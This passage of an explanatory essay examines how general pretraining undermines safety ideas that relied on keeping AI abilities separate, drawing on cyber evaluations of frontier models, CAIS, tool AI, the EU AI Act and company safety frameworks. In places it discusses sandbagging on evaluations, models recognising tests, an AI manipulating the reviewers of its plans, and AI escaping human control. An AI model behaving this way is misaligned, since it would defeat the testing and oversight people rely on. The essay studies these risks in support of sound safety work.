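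Some of the spike may come from how the testers counted. An exploit usually takes several steps and works only if every step does, so counting working exploits is all-or-nothing, like the strict scoring of arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. A moderate improvement in general skill could therefore look like a huge jump in hacking ability.

Broader measures do show a smaller jump. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

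Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Mythos Preview's improvement was clearest in writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities, because earlier models were already good at this and companies had started spending much more on the search.

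Being seven months early is a real jump, but either account could explain it. Anthropic's statement should count for more than Millidge's suspicion, because the company knows what it trained on and he is inferring it from the results. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out targeted training on a closely related task. For example, Anthropic could have trained the model to find and repair flaws without ever rewarding it for an attack. The attacking skill would then be unplanned, but much of it would still come from targeted training.

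Anthropic or an outside auditor could settle most of this with evidence from the training run.

| Evidence | If the skill came from general training | If Anthropic trained for it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the training tasks | few or no tasks that reward a working attack | many such tasks |
| Copies of the model saved during training | hacking improves along with ordinary programming | hacking jumps once security tasks begin |
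| A copy retrained without security tasks | keeps most of the skill | loses most of it |

The records would be the easiest to check, but they would show only what the training included, not how much each part contributed. Retraining a copy would be the most convincing test, but it would take a great deal of computing power for a model of this size, though a developer could try it on a smaller one. The saved copies are a reasonable compromise, because testing them requires no new training.

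Millidge also expects that existing open-weight models could reach a similar level with the right training, and that this will probably happen within a year. If it does, it will show that targeted training is enough to produce the skill, but not that Anthropic produced it that way.

The answer affects how developers can limit a model's abilities. If general training produced the skill, a developer can't avoid it just by leaving attacks out of the reinforcement learning, and every company that builds a good enough programming model will get some of it. If direct training produced it, developers can choose whether to include it, but anyone with a capable open-weight model and a supply of training environments could add it. Millidge thinks those environments are fairly easy to recreate.

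### Did Kimi K3 learn to program without learning to hack?

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to contradict Anthropic's account. Moonshot said K3 trailed only the strongest proprietary models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, across its tests. K3 also ranked first in a comparison of models that build web pages. But it did poorly on hacking tests run by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

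One of these was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The most serious outcome is code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The table shows results from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The percentage for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

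| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| ExploitBench score, including partial progress | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 never completed an exploit, but its score for partial progress shows that it clearly had some ability. It also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, so refusals don't explain its low scores.

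The two institutes call the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and all 41 exploit tasks concern one piece of software. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same results from those models.

People have offered several explanations for the gap.

**Distillation** means training a model on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Claude Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little hacking. K3 could therefore have learned to program without learning to hack. This is The Decoder's inference, and the institutes did not investigate it. The blogger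 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation clearly played a part but is far from a full explanation.

Moonshot may have built few training environments for hacking, whether or not it used Claude's outputs. That would fit Millidge's view that expertise in a subject comes from training on it. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), which suggests it thinks it can adjust this ability separately from others.

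The testers may not have elicited the model's full ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI acknowledged that its methods probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup for them. It was describing earlier models, but the same is likely true of K3. But a slight underestimate would not turn 20 successes into none.

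K3's general ability may be weaker than its headline scores suggest. Jack Clark (2026) suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on popular benchmarks at the expense of other tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but independent evidence also suggests a broader weakness. The Decoder reports that K3 got only about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, where some models from OpenAI and Anthropic score close to 90%. Gaps in Claude's answers are a poor explanation for that result, because Anthropic doesn't block questions about mathematics as it does questions about attacks.

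The last explanation is the most convincing, because K3's hacking looks weak next to that of the leading models of July 2026 but fairly normal for a model of its general ability. Mowshowitz cites an unofficial estimate that puts K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about six months behind the best models. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in UK AISI's network attack test, and K3 reached step 17. Opus 4.6 also almost never wrote a working exploit in Anthropic's tests.

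The comparison is rough because it relies on a preliminary index score and Anthropic's exploit tests were different from ExploitBench. Outside testers also disagreed about K3. One found it worse at security tasks than xAI's Grok 4.5, while another ranked it near GPT-5.5 on a private test. K3 is weak evidence that a developer can build a model that is excellent at programming but can't hack, because the gap may mostly reflect how much general skill the hardest exploits require.

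TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released K3's weights, so independent researchers could now test K3 with the kind of careful setup that the institutes had no chance to use. They could also train a copy on security tasks under controlled conditions. If a little training brought it level with the leading models, missing training would be the best explanation for the gap. If catching up took about as much work as it does in advanced mathematics, K3 probably never had a specific weakness at hacking.

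## Which safety proposals counted on abilities staying separate?

An AI that could program but not hack, as Kimi K3 briefly seemed to be, would fulfil an old hope in AI safety. Between 2012 and 2020, several researchers argued that even a very powerful AI could be safe if its developers kept something out of it. They worried mainly that a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, might pursue goals of its own, and less that criminals might use chatbots.

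Some safety proposals require the system to be ignorant of certain subjects, such as people. Others let it know anything but restrict its intended use, its actions or its goals. Pretraining undermines the first kind far more, because a model that learns to predict web text also learns a little about everything discussed there.

### Keeping the system ignorant

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom divided safety methods into those that limit what an AI can do and those that shape its goals. John Danaher, summarizing the book for IEET, a technology think tank, stresses that Bostrom wanted methods of either kind in place before the AI became superintelligent, because the AI might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

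One way to limit an AI is "stunting", which means restricting its intellectual faculties or the information it gets. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes two difficulties he saw. The developer has to stunt the AI enough to make it harmless without making it useless, and a strong AI might infer a lot from very little information. Bostrom thought that even without a library, a superior mind could learn a good deal from the design choices in its own source code.

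Pretraining makes the problem worse because the developer has already given the model chemistry textbooks, so it doesn't need to deduce chemistry from its source code. If the developer does leave out a topic, the model may still be able to put it together from parts it has learned. Arora and Goyal's theory implies that a competent model combines skills in ways that don't appear in its training data.

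Developers can still stunt a model evenly, by making it smaller or training it less, but this removes harmless abilities along with dangerous ones. Even so, stunting might be worth doing to gain time. The reading-group guide compares methods like this to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a real solution, and suggests that a limited AI might help find one. It also warns that an unconstrained AI could overtake the constrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful.

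Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant wanted more research on a narrower kind of ignorance, an AI's ignorance of people. Their *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) urges caution about any AI that models human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the plans look excellent to reviewers. If the AI has no model of people, the reviewers' approval is good evidence that the plans are sound, because the AI could not have aimed for it. If it does have such a model, the plans may look excellent only because it has worked out what reviewers like.

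Evan Hubinger described a design along these lines, called STEM AI, in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). The developer trains a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspects its internals to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model might design a better battery, but it would be bad at deceiving people because that requires some understanding of them.

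Hubinger acknowledged that STEM AI would struggle to compete at work that involves people, such as being a personal assistant. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that information about people could slip in anyway, because people choose the problems and produce the data.

A model pretrained on ordinary text is almost certain to learn about people, because people write text for other people. A physics textbook reflects its author's guesses about what will confuse a student, and the introduction to a scientific paper is partly an attempt to persuade a referee. Filtering the text is unlikely to prevent this. OpenAI tried to remove other languages from GPT-2's training text, but enough French remained for the model to translate a little, and French is much easier to spot than information about people.

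The best response is to train on something other than human writing. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) was trained on 100 million computer-generated examples and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This roughly fits the STEM AI proposal, but only within one branch of mathematics. STEM AI was attractive because it promised a system that could do research across the sciences, and the models closest to that were trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

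### Planning without acting

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small organization that worked on giving a superintelligence benevolent goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained, among other things, that the institute had neglected a simpler, less ambitious option.

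Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He called software like this a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a set of data. A tool then reports that action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out.

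If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought the steps were separable in practically all existing software, and suspected, without much confidence, that the same was true of intelligence in general. A tool AI could know everything about poisons and human psychology, as long as it only gave advice.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom discussed a similar idea, the oracle, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They defined an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this would be hard to control. Karnofsky thought they were picturing an agent locked in a box, which might use its answers to pursue its goals. He said a tool would have no goals, and so no reason to trick anyone.

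Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that safely explaining a plan to the user is much harder than it sounds. A chess program's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions, which no user can check. If the programmers fix this by favouring explanations that users find convincing, they are selecting for persuasion.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the planning step would need only modest abilities. Researchers took about 30 years to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, and they had to invent new programs to do it. An AI that plans better than people would have to do original research and write its own software. So even if it never acted, such a tool would have many of the abilities that would make an agent dangerous.

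In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs would end up becoming agents. One reason is commercial, since a trading program that has to wait for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The other is that agents should be better even at thinking, because the skill of choosing good actions also helps a system choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An AI without that skill would therefore give worse advice too.

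Language models at first seemed to support Karnofsky's view. GPT-3 acquired a wide range of abilities from text that people had chosen for it, and it only produced more text. Gwern's prediction looks better now, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, and the models search the web and run programs as they work.

Pretraining has also made it very easy to turn a tool into an agent. Whether a pretrained model is one or the other now depends mostly on what people connect it to. A command that deletes a file is text, so a model that can tell a user what to type can delete the file itself once somebody writes a short program that passes its output to the computer. UK AISI's testers gave models this kind of access when they had them attack a simulated company network.

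This doesn't refute tool AI, because a developer can still decline to make the connection. But competitors may make it, and customers may want it. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. Tool AI therefore depends partly on enforcement. More recent designs for AI that doesn't act, such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, face the same pressure.

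### Comprehensive AI Services

The most detailed of these proposals came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2019. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that superintelligent ability could be spread across a large collection of services instead of belonging to a single system. He called this collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. According to a definition on the forum LessWrong, such a service delivers limited results for some task, using limited resources in a limited time.

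Translation was Drexler's main example. A translation system takes in a text, puts out a text and then stops. It might translate better if it had deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would not need a long-term plan.

A collection like this becomes general through services that build other services. Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering some of them. When a request comes in:

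1. A service interprets the request and asks the user about anything unclear.
2. Another looks for an existing service whose tile covers the task.
3. If there is a gap, a development service designs and trains a new system to fill it.
4. Other services test the new system before anyone uses it, then monitor how it performs.

The result could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including research on better AI, without containing such an agent. Drexler thought this would be easier to control. Developers could test each part separately, have independent systems look for flaws in each other's work, and limit what information each part received and remembered. They might also spot problems by watching which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help making neurotoxins should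 raise an alarm.

He also explained how an adviser could avoid manipulating its client, which bears on Yudkowsky's worry about persuasive answers. The adviser can estimate what would happen if the client chose each option, and gain nothing from the client's choice. An adviser that tries to bring about good results has a reason to talk its client into things.

Drexler had two main reasons for expecting AI to develop this way. One was that it already had. "Generality is a challenge, not a default", he wrote, and networks that recognised faces were still separate from networks that translated. Human organisations divide their work too, and he thought there would be little benefit in merging the daily tasks of organic chemistry with those of customer relations. The other was that optimisation narrows a system. If developers keep selecting for speed, low cost and good results at one task, the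 system can't devote much to anything else.

#### How much separation did CAIS need?

CAIS depended much more on separating tasks than on separating knowledge. Drexler expected the parts of a translation system to learn from overlapping subjects, since a part that handles the history of chemistry would benefit from learning both history and chemistry. He said developers would divide up the training to make it work better, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part".

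One part of the report does rely on ignorance. It covers what researchers could do with an AI that is good at building other AIs but that they don't trust. Drexler suggested having such systems compete to produce the smallest program that could still learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation and spacecraft design. Because facts take up space, the smallest programs would leave out knowledge of geography, history, biology and anything else that might support a dangerous plan. Developers could then train the winning program on whatever each job required.

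The first half of that plan is close to current practice, since the code that sets up and trains a language model is short and contains almost no facts about the world. But the second half assumes that each job needs only its own data. Today's developers train the model on text about nearly everything before they give it a job, so it learns the facts that the code left out.

#### The foundation-model objection

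Drexler himself mentioned the criticism that building so many different systems might cost too much. He also acknowledged that CAIS would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that somebody would probably build them unless others actively prevented it. He saw no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

OpenAI published GPT-2 the month after the report came out, and the criticism about cost soon became much stronger. In 2023 one critic, who still agreed with much of CAIS, argued that it had missed the importance of foundation models. Training a new system for every task is wasteful if developers can train one general model and adapt it cheaply. In the critic's hypothetical example, a separate system costs $1 trillion for each task, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task.

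| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and work slowly through the rest. With a general model, nothing happens until someone has spent $999 billion, and then a great many tasks become affordable at about the same time. So even if each service stays narrow, the warning that comes from gradual, task-by-task progress may disappear. Only a few companies could afford to build the general model, and many services would inherit its flaws. (The critic added that having so few developers might also make the industry easier to control.)

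Pretraining also reverses the effect Drexler expected optimisation to have. A system under pressure to do one task well tends to drop everything irrelevant to it, which should have kept a translator narrow. But hardly anything is irrelevant to predicting text on every subject, so the same pressure makes a language model broad.

#### Drexler's reply

When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models were very different from anything he had expected. The models had weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated, and were a sign that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

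But he held that the basic framework still applied, because people were still using AI as a set of services. He wrote that "generality facilitates specialization", since the same general model can translate, summarise or write code, depending on its instructions and fine-tuning.

On this view, developers can build CAIS by giving copies of one model different roles. One copy might propose plans, a second might look for flaws in them, and a third might carry out the steps a person has approved. Each copy would have its own instructions and permissions, and would not need to retain anything between jobs.

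This is a good reply to the claim that pretraining made CAIS obsolete, but how much safety roles preserve depends on the threat. They could help a lot against a system that pursues its own long-term goals, because a model with no lasting memory, money or network access has few ways to pursue them. They help much less against a person who wants to make a nerve agent. A translation service built on a general model still has that model's knowledge of chemistry, which FIDJI lacked, and the person only has to get the service to step outside its role.

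Roles also weaken one of the safeguards in the original design. Drexler wanted AI systems to check each other, and wrote in 2019 that this required them to be diverse, but copies of one model are not very diverse. His answer was that developers can make the copies differ through training and prompts, and can stop them from communicating or remembering past encounters. That should make it hard for them to conspire, but it doesn't help much with shared mistakes. If the original model never learned that a certain kind of valve fails in the cold, the copy that designs the pipeline and the copy that reviews it may both miss the problem. Using models from different developers would be a better check, though even those are trained on much of the same text.

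### Knowing what people want

Pretraining also made the old problem of specifying an AI's goals easier. In 2012, Karnofsky summarised the Singularity Institute's argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its makers specified its goals with great care, because the things people value are a tiny fraction of the things an AI could aim for. Anyone who tried to write those goals down faced a harder version of Lenat's task with Cyc. For example, an instruction to make people happy has to rule out drugging them, along with countless other things nobody would think to mention.

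Drexler suggested a way around this in the same report in which he failed to foresee foundation models. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. A system that learned from news, novels, advice columns and court records could predict what people would approve of, and developers could use its predictions to check an AI's plans. In 2023 Drexler wrote that this had happened. Developers don't have to tell a modern language model that a patient would rather live, which MYCIN's cholera advice didn't take into account.

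This undermines threat models in which an AI does something terrible because it misunderstands a simple request. It does less to undermine those in which the AI understands the request but doesn't care what people meant. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence told to make people happy might realise that its makers hadn't meant brain surgery and operate anyway, because its goal was happiness and not what they had meant. Part of the difficulty was that developers would have to set the goal before the AI knew enough to understand what they wanted. With pretraining, the model gains that knowledge first, while it is still weak enough to correct. Developers can then use the knowledge in post-training, but they still have to get the model to act on it.

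Drexler also noted that predictions of whether people would approve of a plan don't account for side effects that neither the AI nor its checkers have foreseen.

This knowledge also has the drawback that Kumar and Garrabrant described. A model that can predict what people would approve of can also predict what would win over the reviewers of a transit plan. A developer who tried to prevent this by keeping knowledge about people out of the model would also deprive it of common sense about what they want.

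## What happens to rules and risk assessments that take dangers one at a time?

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, GPT-3 was almost a year old, but the draft still suited systems like FIDJI. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, the use their makers had in mind. Software for choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter had to meet almost none.

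A general model has no single intended purpose. One company might use it to screen job applicants and another to suggest recipes. Rules based on intended purpose also don't cover someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, because no company lists that as an intended use.

Lawmakers kept the purpose categories, but before passing the Act in 2024 they added separate duties for general-purpose models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many products. The definition mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", which is a fair description of pretraining.

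Generality is hard to measure, so the EU uses computation as a stand-in. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Above 10^25 operations, *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a very large scale.

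A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10^23 operations. It would count as a general-purpose model, but it used only about 3% of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give companies that build on them the information they need, and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through outside experts, and require providers to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The Commission can also fine providers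 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The number of operations is a poor guide to which dangers a model poses, since it is the same whether the training text was about viruses or novels. The threshold is also out of date. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission has been reviewing the threshold, but the Act still had the same number in late July. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

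Once a model is over the threshold, the EU again divides dangers by subject. Its voluntary code of practice calls for developers to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. AI companies were already using similar lists in their own frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, 11 other companies followed, and the frameworks then influenced the EU's Act and state laws in California and New York.

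### How companies divide up the dangers

The table compares the lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A threshold is a level of ability at which the company thinks a model needs stronger safeguards.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | two thresholds, for known and new weapons | two thresholds, High and Critical | a threshold that also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
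| Cyberattacks | no threshold | High and Critical | a threshold |
| Manipulating people | no threshold | left to other policies | an exploratory threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | a threshold | High and Critical | two thresholds |
| AI that escapes human control | a threshold | under study | a lower "tracked" level |

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by working out the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifying the "minimal set of capabilities" each one requires. Its testers check whether a model is getting close to a threshold. Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of them acceptable to release, because it shouldn't have the abilities that severe harm requires.

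This is a new form of the old argument for compartmentalization. Brooks thought a machine would lack dangerous abilities because nobody had built them, whereas companies now train a general model first and then test it for those abilities.

The differences between the columns suggest that the categories are partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although it restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill. OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its framework, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for it. OpenAI also has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on legal limits on computation that play no part in the company's own thresholds.

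### Abilities that arrive without a plan

A list of thresholds can cover only dangers somebody has foreseen. OpenAI also lists "Research Categories", such as long-range autonomy and nuclear weapons, for which it is still working out threat models and tests. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because "predefined tests may miss emerging risks".

A model can also gain an ability suddenly in an area its developer is watching closely. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. No earlier model had been above High. The evidence came from tests "over the past few days", and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its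 stricter security rules.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The domain approach worked in this case because OpenAI had written a category for hacking, tests for it, and a response plan years before Astra. If Astra had improved just as much in a subject with no tests, OpenAI might not have noticed.

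### One improvement can raise several risks

Google DeepMind acknowledges that assessing any of the risks it tracks requires looking at "cross-cutting" abilities such as reasoning, using tools and understanding science. A model that improves at these may move closer to several risk thresholds at once, even if its developer was only trying to build a better assistant.

The clearest case is AI that does AI research. Anthropic warns that this ability alone could speed up progress until all the other threats on its list "develop very quickly". Google DeepMind recommends its highest level of security for models that could replace its own research teams, because someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could use it to reach abilities far beyond the company's other thresholds.

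Anthropic's threshold for AI research therefore mostly concerns the overall speed of progress. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach double its usual rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times. At double that rate, two years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

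In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, though no single model had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the earlier statement is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The filing's conclusion would be hard to reach by testing one model on one subject at a time.

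### Why a failed test proves little

A model that writes a working exploit in a test has shown that it can write exploits, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the testers' prompts and tools in the number of attempts they allowed.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is

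1 − (1 − p)^N

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will usually fail a test that allows one attempt. Given 20 attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if a model fails 100 times in a row, its success rate could still be around 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in testing. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, including having the model write out its reasoning and best-of-N, in which the model tries several times and the testers keep the best result. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found that only seven covered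 elicitation.

Google DeepMind says it has to interpret its tests conservatively because other people may try harder than the testers did. It makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into speeding up that research than it does, so it can also judge by how much its models have helped its own staff. It can't judge weapons risks this way because its staff aren't trying to make weapons.

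Further training is an even bigger problem for open-weight models. Their developers can test the weights they release, but not every version others might make by fine-tuning them.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It acknowledges that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

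Developers have responded by taking precautions without waiting to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before concluding that the model had reached that level. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

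Developers who treat every ability they can't rule out as present are responding sensibly to weak evidence, but they will restrict some harmless models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

General models have got far in biology, a specialist subject. Jasper Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test* in 2025 to measure how well models can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Dozens of virologists with doctorates helped write its 322 questions. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and lists several statements about it. The respondent must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

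The questions focus on practical knowledge that people usually learn in the lab and rarely write down. Feigenbaum had struggled to get the same kind of knowledge out of experts.

Götting's team gave virologists questions from their own specialties and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on questions from their own fields.

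The all-or-nothing scoring helps explain the low human score. If each question has five statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would get about 0.74^5, or 22%, of the questions right. At 85% per statement, the score would be 44%. So o3 may have been only moderately better than the virologists at judging individual statements, even though it got twice as many questions right. Strict scoring is still reasonable here, because one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

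Developers now use the test routinely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a version with 172 questions that need images and 107 that are text-only. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, and the report places Beam among the best models on the test. Beam's developers also used a companion test about pathogens that biosecurity experts had chosen for their potential use in weapons.

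These results undermine the assumption that a general model will know a little about every subject but never enough about one to replace a specialist. They are much weaker evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the Beam report stresses that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Answering questions about a failed experiment is also easier than carrying out a successful one, which also requires equipment, materials and manual skill.

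### The case for keeping the dangers separate

If so many abilities improve together, companies could in principle replace their lists of separate dangers with one measure of general ability. The main argument against this is that each kind of harm has its own requirements. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers designing the agent, checking that it works, preparing it and spreading it. To cross that threshold, a model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model could be excellent at troubleshooting virology and still fail at one of the other stages.

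Society can also defend itself better against some dangers than others. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, hacking or manipulation, but for different reasons. A leaked model that helps with weapons could be highly damaging, because some of those weapons are hard to defend against, but the people it would help most probably couldn't steal it. For hacking, Google DeepMind thinks defenders can respond with automated tools, so more expensive security probably isn't worthwhile. Manipulation works more slowly, and society has ways to defend against it. If one of these reasons stopped being true, the company couldn't tell from a single risk score which models were affected.

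Models are also better at some tasks than others. Kimi K3, for example, did far better at building web pages than at writing exploits, a difference that a general score would not show.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common measure anyway. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly "harness" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He therefore wants companies to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss from pretraining:

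perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of the losses OpenAI measured on private code it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models well enough.

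Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that companies measure their losses on different code, so the numbers aren't comparable. He added that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The difference in scores came from training after pretraining. Kaplan argued that if companies limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous.

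Kaplan's objection is good, but it applies only partly to the EU's threshold, because the Act counts all the computation used in training. Even so, that total would be the same whether the reinforcement learning taught a model to hack or to book flights.

General measures are more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding what is dangerous. When Google DeepMind updates a model, it uses general benchmarks, among other things, to judge whether the model has improved enough to need a new assessment. If it has, testers examine each danger separately. In the EU, the amount of computation similarly triggers a duty to look for particular risks. The weak point in both approaches is elicitation, because even a well-timed test misses an ability that the testers fail to draw out.

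### What companies changed in 2026

Several of the year's revisions made the categories less separate. Anthropic's rewrite in February introduced Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it assesses the threats one by one and then gives an overall level of risk. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for future abilities, and now expects developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe.

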